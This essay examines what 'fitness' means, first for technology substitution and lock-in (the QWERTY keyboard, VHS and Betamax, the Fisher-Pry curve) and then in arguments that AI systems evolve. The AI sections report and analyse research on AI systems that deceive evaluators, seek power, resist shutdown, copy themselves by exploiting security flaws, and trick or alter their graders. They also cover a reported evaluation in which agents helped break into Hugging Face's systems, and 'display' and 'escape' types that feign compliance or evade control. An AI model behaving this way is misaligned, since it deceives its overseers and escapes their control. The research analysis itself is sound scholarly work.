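These counts diverged for the typewriter that E. Remington & Sons began making in 1873. Its letters struck the paper from below, so typists could not see what they had just typed. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report that typewriters with visible print went on sale in the mid-1890s and dominated from about 1900, though Remington kept making the blind kind until 1915. Visible-print typewriters, and later computers, kept the blind machine's QWERTY keyboard layout.

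The invented figures below show how much the counts can differ in such a case. Every machine lasts exactly ten years, and visible machines go on sale in year 6.

| | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind machines sold per year (last five years) | 20,000 | 12,000 | 0 |
| Visible machines sold per year (last five years) | 0 | 48,000 | 80,000 |
| Blind share of new purchases | 100% | 20% | 0% |
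| Blind machines in use | 100,000 | 160,000 | 60,000 |
| New machines per year with the blind machine's keyboard | 20,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |

Between years 5 and 10, sales of the blind machine fell by 40% and its share of purchases fell by four fifths, but the number in use rose by 60% because none had worn out yet. The number of users could have risen even faster if two typists had begun to share each old machine. By year 15 nobody was buying blind machines, but every new typewriter had their keyboard layout. As with the IBM PC, whether the technology counts as fit depends on whether we assign fitness to the machine or to its layout.

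### The substitution curve

Forecasters often track a new technology's share as it replaces an old one. The standard model comes from *A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971), which found that the model fitted a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well.

Suppose sales of the new technology grow at the rate g₁ and sales of the old one at the rate g₂. The growth rates may vary, but the difference between them, k = g₁ − g₂, stays constant. If f is the new technology's share of sales, then f/(1 − f) is its sales divided by the old technology's sales. This ratio, the odds, grows at the rate k, so its natural logarithm rises by k every year:

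ln[f/(1 − f)] = kt + constant

Solving for f gives an S-shaped curve, where m is the date at which the new technology reaches half the market:

f = 1/(1 + exp[−k(t − m)])

The replicator equation leads to the same curve. It makes the new technology's share change at the rate f(g₁ − G), where G is the growth rate of the whole market. With two technologies, G = fg₁ + (1 − f)g₂, so g₁ − G = (1 − f)(g₁ − g₂) = k(1 − f), and therefore

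rate of change of f = kf(1 − f)

Fisher and Pry's equation is the replicator equation for two technologies whose fitness differs by a constant amount, where fitness means growth in sales.

Suppose a new technology goes from 10% to 50% of sales in five years. Its odds rise from 1/9 to 1 and their logarithm rises from −2.20 to 0, so k is 2.20/5, or about 0.44 a year. At this rate, the odds multiply by nine every five years.

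| Year | Odds (new to old) | Log odds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 10% |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | +2.20 | 90% |
| 15 | 81 to 1 | +4.39 | 98.8% |

The technology's share rises by 4.7 percentage points in the first year, 10.8 in the fifth and 4.7 in the tenth, although its fitness advantage stays constant. The yearly gain in log odds is therefore a better measure of relative fitness than the yearly gain in share.

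A forecaster using only the first five years of data would predict that the new technology will have 90% of new sales in year 10. Its share of machines in use would be smaller. If total sales are steady and machines last ten years, the new technology will account for about 15% of machines in use when it has half of new sales, and half of them when it has 90% of new sales.

A good fit to past substitutions may also make the model look more accurate than it is, because a sample of completed substitutions leaves out technologies that reached 10% of the market and then faded. The managers Denrell described overlooked failed firms in much the same way.

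### What changes the difference in fitness

The gap between the two growth rates can shrink because buyers differ. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, which shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but could spin only a narrow range of cotton grades, so manufacturers with access to other grades kept buying mules. A forecast that extended the ring's early gains to a 99% market share would have been wrong.

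Growth can also change a technology's costs. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, whereas supersonic aircraft improved quickly once designers had experience of flying them. A third technology can arrive and take sales from both the old one and its replacement.

Arthur was most interested in increasing returns, where each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter. In his model, people from two groups choose between technologies A and B, one person at a time and in random order, and never switch. For example, with no earlier adopters, members of one group might get a payoff of 22 from A and 10 from B, while members of the other get 12 from A and 20 from B. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its payoff.

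At first, each person picks their own group's favourite, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each choice, as if by coin toss. If B gets seven adopters ahead, its lead is worth 14, which outweighs the first group's preference of 12 for A, and everyone chooses B from then on. If A gets five ahead, its lead is worth 10, which outweighs the other group's preference of 8 for B, and everyone chooses A. On average, one technology gets far enough ahead after 35 choices, and its share then climbs towards 100%. Arthur calls this lock-in. A small subsidy for the loser won't reverse it, because the gap in payoffs widens with every adoption.

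The chance that A gets five ahead before B gets seven ahead is 7/12, or 58%. B therefore takes the market 42% of the time, even though A has the higher average payoff across the two groups (17 against 15). Someone who saw that one design had nearly all the sales, and had no other reason to favour either, could be only 58% confident that it had the higher average payoff. Under constant returns, by contrast, each group would keep buying its favourite, and the shares would settle near 50% whatever the order of the early choices.

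Lock-in can also happen without luck. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives an example in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B improves faster with use. Each adopter in turn chooses A, although a large population would have done better with B.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reply that this requires people to be oddly ignorant. If they know the payoffs and share in the benefits of later adoptions, they can all choose B from the start. If B has an owner, such as a patent holder, the owner can subsidise early users and recover the money from later ones.

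Ownership is the stronger part of this reply. Knowledge alone may not be enough, because a person who expects everyone else to choose A does better by choosing A too. Arthur's 1989 article similarly argues that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in more likely.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous supposed case of lock-in to a bad design is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, recounts that Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Other manufacturers soon found ways to avoid typebars, and some sold a keyboard with the letters DHIATENSOR in the middle row, which can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

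David's explanation begins with touch typing, which developed on Remington machines in the late 1880s. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that offices used. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted their keyboards to typists' habits, which were harder to change.

David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His independent measures of quality were typing speed and the cost of retraining. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to the Navy, typists who switched to it gained enough speed to repay the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

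Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), and summarised their case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The Navy reported that 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75% faster, while 18 given more QWERTY training became 28% faster. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's improvement from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four, which made the QWERTY group's improvement look smaller. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment.

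Liebowitz and Margolis also judged the keyboards by speed and retraining cost, but they relied on a 1956 trial by Earle Strong for the US government. Ten typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When these typists and ten QWERTY typists of matching skill then trained further, the QWERTY typists improved faster.

Strong's trial was small, and it tested whether an employer should retrain experienced typists, not whether a beginner would end up faster on Dvorak's keyboard. Dvorak had compared beginners, but they were of different ages and went to different schools. The huge advantage that David reported therefore looks very doubtful, but an advantage of a few per cent, which some studies of hand and finger movements suggest, remains possible.

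Liebowitz and Margolis also make a weaker argument, that the commercial failure of rival keyboards suggests those keyboards had no real advantage. This argument is circular because it assumes that the market chose well, which is the point in dispute.

Galbraith and Kay use another measure of quality, the risk of jamming. In Sholes's machine, two neighbouring typebars were likely to clash if the typist struck them in quick succession. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, Galbraith and Kay counted 146 places where consecutive letters would have used neighbouring bars with QWERTY, against 2,358 with Dvorak's layout. An alphabetical keyboard did even worse. QWERTY was therefore well suited to the machine of 1873, though this doesn't show that it was better than the DHIATENSOR keyboard, which ran on machines without typebars. Computers have no typebars either,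 so jamming is not a reason to prefer QWERTY on them.

Early events may have decided which keyboard won even if none was much better than the others. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history often matters in this harmless way, and that people sometimes make choices that turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known. They deny only that there is convincing evidence of markets staying with a choice that people knew, or could have known, was worse than a feasible alternative.

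### Video recorders

Sony's Betamax went on sale in April 1975, and its rival VHS reached American shops in the summer of 1977. By mid-1979, VHS was outselling Beta by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. People who exchanged tapes or rented films had a reason to buy the more common format, so there were increasing returns to adoption. Arthur suggested in 1990 that luck and corporate manoeuvring had given VHS its early advantage, and that if Beta was technically superior, as many people claimed, the better format had lost.

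Those who call Beta superior usually mean that its picture was better. Liebowitz and Margolis cite four *Consumer Reports* reviews, of which two preferred the VHS picture, one preferred Beta's, and one found no difference. Their main measure is playing time. Beta launched with one-hour tapes and had reached only two hours when VHS arrived in the United States with four. The larger VHS cassette held more tape, so it could always offer a better combination of picture quality and playing time.

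Anyone can measure playing time without looking at sales. It is harder to show independently that buyers should care more about it than about Beta's smaller cassette, and Liebowitz and Margolis partly rely on sales to do so. But before the American company RCA sold any VHS machines, it said publicly that a home recorder had to record for at least two hours. That makes playing time a more credible explanation than one devised after VHS had won.

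The case also counts against the idea that an early lead is always decisive, since Beta had the American market almost to itself for two years and then lost it. It is consistent with Arthur's model, in which a lead becomes permanent only once it is large enough. After VHS moved ahead, increasing returns may have turned a modest advantage into a monopoly.

### Counting descendants

Measures of descent count the later technologies that build on an earlier one. For patents, researchers usually count the later patents that cite the earlier one as relevant prior work. In a 1990 study of medical scanners, Manuel Trajtenberg found that weighting each patent by the number of later patents citing it tracked independent estimates of the scanners' value to society much better than a simple count of patents did.

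But a citation doesn't prove descent. Juan Alcácer and Michelle Gittelman found in 2006 that patent examiners had added two thirds of the citations in the average American patent, so the inventor may never have seen the earlier work. Citation counts also miss designs that nobody patented. Galbraith and Kay note that one of Sholes's patents shows QWERTY in a drawing but doesn't claim the layout. Dvorak's layout has its own patent, so it could have more recorded offspring than QWERTY despite having far fewer users.

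Software can leave a more direct record. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million AI models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They count a model as another's offspring if its page names the other as its source and it is one of the following:

- a finetune, which someone has trained further for a particular purpose
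- an adapter, a small add-on that changes how the original behaves
- a quantization, a compressed version that stores the model's numbers less precisely
- a merge, which combines two or more models

IBM's Granite 3.1 model has 146 descendants over several generations, but only 18 direct offspring. Of those, 13 are quantizations, which are more like copies than new designs, so a stricter count would give five. The choice of measure can also change which model ranks first. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, has the most offspring, but the most downloaded model is one that detects explicit images.

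As with market share, a model's number of descendants can reflect how early it appeared as well as how good it is. Biologists call it a founder effect when a trait is common because a few early ancestors happened to have it. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses the same collection of models to study how the ability to handle both images and text spread among open language models.

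A model with many descendants has not necessarily spread its traits. Laufer and colleagues compared the models' descriptions and found that two finetunes of the same model tend to resemble each other more than either resembles its parent. Developers change models in similar directions, for instance by listing fewer languages and keeping English. English-only models can therefore become more common even if they have no more offspring than multilingual ones. In the Price equation, that increase would count as change within lineages, not as selection.

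## What does fitness mean in arguments that AI systems evolve?

Developers often build a new AI model from an older one, so models have descendants that an observer can count, as Laufer and colleagues did on Hugging Face. Some researchers use the theory of evolution to predict what later generations of AI will be like. The best-known prediction comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that competition will tend to produce AI systems that deceive people, gather power and avoid being switched off, even if nobody sets out to build them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

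1. AI systems differ in their goals, knowledge and abilities.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers (or AI systems themselves) copy, modify or imitate what already exists.
3. Some systems propagate more than others.
4. So natural selection acts on AI systems.
5. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the special conditions that produce altruism among animals are unlikely to make AI systems altruistic towards people.
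6. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken the safety measures that could counteract selection.
7. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks calls the second one "retention", meaning the resemblance between successive versions, not the chance that an adopter keeps a practice. To illustrate the later steps, he imagines one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it.

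### Four kinds of propagation

Hendrycks defines an AI system's fitness as its "degree of propagation", but he counts four outcomes as propagation. The first is adoption by users. He writes that features such as tabbed browsing led more people to download Google's Chrome browser. The second is imitation, as when rivals of TikTok began showing short clips, or when Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. The third is avoiding shutdown, since a system that is hard to remove may stay in use longer. The fourth is influence over people and resources, the subject of his conclusion.

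A trait that helps an AI system by one measure of fitness may not help it by another. Suppose two AI assistants each start with 1,000 business customers. Assistant A is easy to remove, and 30% of its customers drop it every year. Assistant B is so tied into its customers' other software that only 10% drop it. But buyers are wary of getting stuck with B, so each year it gains new customers equal to 15% of its existing ones, compared with 50% for A. Five rivals copy A's design, and none copies B's. A handles $100,000 a year for each customer, and B handles $1 million.

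| Outcome after five years | Assistant A | Assistant B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original customers that never removed it | 168 | 590 | B |
| All customers | 2,488 | 1,276 | A |
| Rival products with the same design | 5 | 0 | A |
| Money it handles in a year | $249 million | $1.28 billion | B |

Being hard to remove makes B fitter if fitness means staying in place, but less fit if it means adoption or imitation. The last row matters most to someone worried about the influence of AI systems, although adoption and imitation are easier to observe.

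The four outcomes also concern the fitness of different things. Users adopt a product, rivals imitate a design, and an operator shuts down a running copy. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and many copies can run from one file of them. If a company shuts down one of 10,000 running copies, the file survives. A running copy therefore fails Hodgson and Knudsen's first test for an interactor, which is that the replicators it carries will probably perish when it does. Behaviour that keeps one copy running may not benefit the weights, and if it alarms the company, the company could withdraw the whole model.

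Hendrycks also compares the fitness of AI systems with that of humans, mainly by their speed, memory and ability to learn. These capabilities do not necessarily lead to propagation. For example, IBM retired Deep Blue after it beat the world chess champion in 1997. Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that selection favours AIs over humans, but a program that replaces a clerk gains a share of paid tasks without in itself reducing the number of children the clerk has, so share of tasks is a different measure from biological fitness.

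### True by definition?

Hendrycks writes that "by definition" an AI that does not preserve itself will be less likely to propagate. Whether the claim is circular depends on what "preserve itself" means.

If "survive" means "continue to exist", the claim that the fittest AI systems survive is true by definition only when fitness is defined as survival. The claim can be false when fitness is defined as the number of copies a system leaves. A Pacific salmon dies soon after it spawns, and a program that runs for a week may leave more copies than one that runs for a year.

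If "preserve itself" means "act in ways that prevent shutdown", the claim is not circular. Engineers can measure before release how often a system interferes with attempts to switch it off, and someone else can later count its users or successors. The results could support or contradict the claim. It combines the empirical claims that systems which act this way stay in use longer, that staying in use leads to more copies or successors, and that the successors inherit the behaviour.

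Hendrycks supports the first claim by comparing an AI that is simple to deactivate with one that a company has built into its daily operations. The company would plausibly keep the built-in AI longer, because removing it would be expensive. The second claim is weaker, and his own history of web browsers includes a counterexample. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites required it, yet people abandoned it for better browsers. Microsoft's tactics may have delayed the browser's decline, but they did not give it many descendants.

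Hendrycks's use of "selfish" raises a similar problem. He calls behaviour selfish if it increases the propagation of a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. If fitness is propagation, selection favours selfishness almost by definition, and an assistant that spreads because it is honest and helpful might count as selfish too. The alarming claim, that deception, power-seeking and disregard for people increase propagation, needs evidence about what makes people or machines copy an AI system.

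### Breeding without wolves

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that these are minimal and that a process can meet them without resembling the evolution of wild animals. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most typical cases, offspring inherit traits from a few parents and differ from them by small, undirected changes. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from many sources at once and may redesign a system completely. Above all, they have some understanding of what a change will do before they make it.

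Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI development is more like domestication. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* (Human Progress), Boudry explains that animals are domesticated if humans control their reproduction and feral if they have escaped that control. Breeders seldom let a dog that attacks people have puppies, so aggression towards humans lowers a dog's fitness. Some breeds are aggressive towards other animals because their breeders wanted that. Similarly, if people decide which AI systems to copy, they can select for obedience. Blind selection, in which nobody chooses, tends to produce creatures that fight for their own survival.

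This reply undermines the inference that if selection acts on AI systems, it makes them selfish. Fitness can mean propagation in both cases, but the traits that increase it depend on who does the copying. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision and competed for survival.

Their reply is weaker against Hendrycks's example of the agent whose rule is not to get caught. That agent may fully obey the company that uses it, and other companies may copy it for that reason. Domestication protects the breeder's interests, and the breeder may not care about everyone else's. The reply is therefore more reassuring about AI systems that resist their owners than about ones that help their owners harm other people.

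### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in "Evolvable AI", published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They distinguish two scenarios, which Boudry describes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the commentary he later published in PNAS.

| Scenario | Who decides what counts as success | Who controls reproduction | Example |
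|---|---|---|---|
| Breeder | People | People | Developers keep the programs with the best test scores |
| Ecosystem | Nobody: it emerges from competition | No human | Programs in the Tierra simulation copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time |

The Tierra simulation has produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites, though its programs cannot leave the simulation. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites programs that write code, and the results become candidates for further rewriting. Boudry objects that this is breeding, because a program's chance of having offspring depends largely on coding tests that humans chose.

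They also disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and his co-authors say that the replication of these models looks more like ecology than husbandry, because many users, hobbyists and competitors affect which versions spread. Boudry answers that these people are still breeders, like the thousands of farmers and dog owners who produced the traditional varieties of crops and dogs without a central plan. He adds that breeders' differing tastes make it less likely that one selfish type of AI will take over.

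Another dispute is about intelligence. Breeding animals for milk or wool had little effect on whether farmers could control them. Müller and his co-authors point out that developers will select AI for cognitive ability, and so may close the gap in intelligence that makes control possible. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess programs act only on a chessboard, so their record is weak evidence about agents that can use computers and spend money.

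In July, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) added that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a system given a million tasks a day will fail about ten times daily. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits without understanding their genetics. That is true, but a developer may release a million copies of a misjudged system, whereas a breeder who misjudges a dog has one dangerous animal.

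Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions or copied themselves to other computers by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. The experiments show that an ecosystem scenario is technically possible, but not that selection has begun to favour the systems that copy themselves best.

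The two sides are close on policy. According to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "Evolvable AI" recommends that AI reproduction stay under complete and centralised human control. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Their remaining disagreement is about how near the danger is, and neither side offers a way to measure that. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable thresholds so that regulators would know when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. One possible indicator is the proportion of running copies that nobody authorised.

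### When AI systems design their successors

Domestication usually proceeds by small steps, but an AI system that designs its own successor could change almost everything in one step. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this possibility. Each program proposes new programs, and humans decide only how much computing resource to give them. A program's fitness is the amount of computing resource that humans allot to its descendants.

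Let fₘ be the fitness of program m, and let Qₙₘ be the probability that m designs program n. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then

yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘfₘyₘ(t)

where the sum is over all programs m. Suppose there are 10 units of a program with a fitness of 3, and it designs program X with probability 0.2 and program Y with probability 0.8. The next generation contains 10 × 3 × 0.2 = 6 units of X and 24 units of Y.

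Harris shows that average fitness can fall even when humans give more resources to the programs they prefer. In the simplest case, each program designs exactly one successor, which has half its parent's fitness. Fitness then falls towards zero, because humans can fund only the programs that exist. Fisher's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the decline happens within lineages and is not an effect of selection.

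A fit program may also be bad at designing successors, so its long-run success depends on its whole line of descent. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent. He averages the fitness of a program's descendants in each generation, weighted by how common they are, and takes the geometric mean of those averages across generations. The lineage exponent is the value this mean approaches as the number of generations grows, if such a value exists.

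In an invented example, program A has a fitness of 4, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

| Generations later | Size of A's lineage | Size of B's lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 512 |

A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's descendants take over, although A was four times as fit. Someone who compared the two programs after one generation would have wrongly picked A. A descendant's lineage exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces.

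Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest value that the programs can reach if two conditions hold:

- Fitness is bounded, which means that no program can exceed some finite limit.
- Every program has at least a fixed chance, η (eta), of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies.

Locked copies prevent the population from losing a good design. If a program reaches a fitness of 1.9, its locked copies multiply by 1.9 in each generation, whatever its other descendants are like. After 50 generations, they will have grown more than 100,000 times as much as a lineage that multiplies by 1.5. Fitter lineages eventually crowd out those below the maximum, and almost the whole population ends up close to the limit.

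A weaker condition, that every program has some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, sets a lower bound on long-run growth, but average fitness may still go up and down forever. Without a limit on fitness, even locking may fail to eliminate bad programs, because a new program can be so fit that its offspring far outnumber all the older locked copies, and most of those offspring may be useless.

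Software is easy to copy exactly, so locking is more plausible for AI than for animals. However, each program's fitness is fixed in the model, whereas customers may stop paying for a chatbot once they have seen a better one. The maximum is also only the best these programs can reach by designing successors, and better programs may exist that none of them would ever design.

### Rewarding what looks useful

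Even maximum fitness is good for people only if they have rewarded the right thing. Hendrycks lists being useful and merely appearing useful as separate traits that can make people adopt an AI. Harris shows that if genuine capability and deceiving human evaluators both add to a program's fitness, evolution will select for both.

Suppose evaluators give programs computing resources in proportion to their scores. A program can earn up to 10 points by doing its work well, and up to 5 more by making the work look better than it is, so the best honest program scores 10 and the best deceptive one scores 15. If the conditions for convergence hold and programs can reach 15, nearly all of them will end up both highly capable and highly deceptive. If instead each point gained by deception reduced real performance by two points, the best honest program would score highest.

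People control reproduction throughout this example, so it is a case of domestication. Breeders can select only for what they can detect, so a program that deceives them is fit by their own standard. Boudry argues that what looks like deception in current language models is imitation of human writing, and that a deployed model's future does not depend on deceiving anyone. That may be true of a single conversation, but if developers use evaluations to decide which versions to keep, a tendency to mislead evaluators can spread even if no program has an interest in its own survival.

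Harris suggests basing reproduction on an objective task instead of human judgement. That would remove the advantage of flattering an evaluator, but the task may also be a poor measure of what people want. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the ones that score best. When the score measures the wrong thing, testing more variants makes the agents reach the wrong behaviour faster, while their scores keep rising.

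Automated graders can also be attacked. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI that involved roughly 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity was aimed at figuring out, tricking or altering their grader. About 700 agents also helped break into Hugging Face's systems.

Harsher penalties for AI systems judged to be self-directed may not help. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI in part of their coevolution model. The self-directed type devotes everything to its own replication, and the compliant type gives up 10% of its growth to serve people. The display type gives up 15% to look compliant, and the escape type gives up 20% to replicate where humans can't restrict it. Evaluators misjudge the first two types 10% of the time, and they cut the growth of any system they judge to be self-directed. The table shows each type's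 growth as a fraction of what it would be if the type gave up nothing and was never penalized.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Grows fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

In this model, compliant systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, self-directed systems lose less to the penalty than compliant ones lose by serving people and being penalised by mistake. Above it, compliant systems lose so much to mistaken penalties that systems that merely look compliant overtake them. If evaluators made mistakes only 5% of the time, compliant systems would outgrow both other kinds at any penalty. Better evaluation therefore does more good in the model than harsher penalties.

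### One individual or many?

To calculate growth rates like these, a researcher has to decide what to count. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's observation that one AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that run briefly for particular tasks, with no lasting entity behind them. Lo and Zhao count computing power instead. They define an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, and a lineage as all the individuals that share an inherited policy.

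A population can grow when measured by total computing power, as Lo and Zhao measure it, even as the number of copies falls. Suppose a developer replaces 1,000 copies of a small model, each using one unit of computing power, with 200 copies of its successor, each using ten. The number of copies falls by 80%, but the total computing power doubles from 1,000 units to 2,000.

What counts as one individual also affects which behaviour selection favours. In the main part of the model, an individual can either be aligned, which means that it spends some of its resources on a service to humans, or use everything to replicate. Alignment slows growth in normal times, but it acts as insurance against occasional shocks, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, that hit every member of a lineage at once. After a shock, humans prefer to restore the individuals that have helped them. Because growth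 compounds and the whole lineage shares the same luck, a mixture of the two behaviours can do better in the long run than either one alone.

Let p be the chance of a shock in each generation, c the fraction of its resources that an aligned individual gives up, and h the lineage's own ability to recover divided by humans' ability to restore it. If humans always recognise aligned individuals and give them no other rewards, the share of aligned individuals that maximises long-run growth is

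p/c − (1 − p)h

or the nearest possible share if this is below 0 or above 1. With a 5% chance of a shock and a cost of 10%, a lineage that cannot recover on its own does best when half its members are aligned.

This formula assumes that each individual acts independently. Lo and Zhao also consider the opposite case, in which all members of a lineage act alike in each generation. The lineage can't spread its risk, and except in a tie, either full alignment or none is best. With the same figures, full alignment is best when h is at most about 0.16.

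| Lineage's own recovery ability relative to humans' (h) | Best aligned share if members act independently | Best aligned share if members act together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 21.5% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% |

Both columns use the same shocks, costs and human responses. When h is 0.1, selection favours more alignment if the members act together than if they act independently. When h is 0.3, the reverse is true. A prediction about whether selection will make AI systems helpful therefore depends partly on how closely copies of the same model coordinate. Lo and Zhao consider independence most natural for copies that people deploy separately, and only an approximation when several individuals are parts of one larger system.

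## What does fitness mean in arguments that competition forces organisations to rely on AI?

Hendrycks's argument is about which AI systems will spread, and a related argument applies to the organisations that use them. Even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants, competition might still favour the firms and governments that hand the most work and decisions to AI, until people have little influence over those organisations. Researchers call this a structural risk because it arises from competition and incentives among many actors rather than from one faulty system or ill-meaning user.

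The fullest statement of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will become able to do most jobs, including management and government, better or more cheaply than people.
2. Organisations that resist replacing people with AI will lose out to organisations that do not resist.
3. So economies, states and cultures will stop depending on people.
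4. These systems have served people's interests largely because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation.
5. So they will come to serve people's interests less, and people may be unable to reverse the change.

As evidence that dependence matters, Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded largely by oil revenue, which need little from taxpayers and can act more independently of them.

The selection step in this argument is the claim that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not". The sentence before it is about "decision-makers at all levels", so what has fitness could be a manager, a firm or a government. "Displaced" could therefore mean that a board replaces the manager, that the firm closes, or that the government loses influence.

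Competition can reduce human involvement without displacing many organisations. Suppose half of 100 firms require a manager to approve every important decision. Over five years, 10 of those 50 firms close and another 30 drop the requirement, while the 50 firms that never had it all survive. The proportion of firms with human approval falls from 50% to 11%. In the Price equation, closures account for about 6 of the 39 percentage points, and policy changes within surviving firms account for the other 33. Kulveit and colleagues describe both processes. Fear of displacement may cause most of the change, in which case a few bankruptcies could transform a whole industry.

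### Related arguments

Kulveit and colleagues draw on several earlier writers. They summarise the political scientist Allan Dafoe as arguing in 2015 that economic and military competition constrains how societies develop on a large scale, even if everyone can make uncompetitive choices for a while. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, imagined a network of automated companies that eventually destroys the conditions for human life without anyone intending it. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described "influence-seeking" patterns of behaviour that could come to dominate large systems. The table separates the explicit claims about success in each argument from what a reader has to supply.

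| Argument | Bearer of fitness | Stated measure of success | Left to inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues on firms | Firms | Competitiveness | Whether uncompetitive firms close, shrink or only earn less |
| Kulveit and colleagues on culture | Ideas and practices | Replication and persistence | Which counts when the two disagree |
| Kulveit and colleagues on states | States | Power relative to other states | Whether weak states disappear, obey or copy the strong |
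| Dafoe | Societies | Success in economic and military competition | Whether uncompetitive societies end or change course |
| Critch | Companies, countries and methods of production | Fast and plentiful production | Whether slow companies close |
| Christiano | Patterns of behaviour | Influence | How to measure influence |

### Firms, cultures and states

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". They argue that AI systems may eventually make better and faster decisions about investments and supplies, and that a company can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that don't apply to software. Investors would therefore put their money into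 companies that can expand without hiring. This suggests that fitness here means growth, but a slow-growing company may still be profitable and last a long time.

The measure is clearest for culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, practices and values as variants that spread according to how well they replicate and persist. Their most concrete example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. But AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent this behaviour. Sydney is therefore much more successful if we count the models that can imitate it than if we count the products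 that behave like it in ordinary use.

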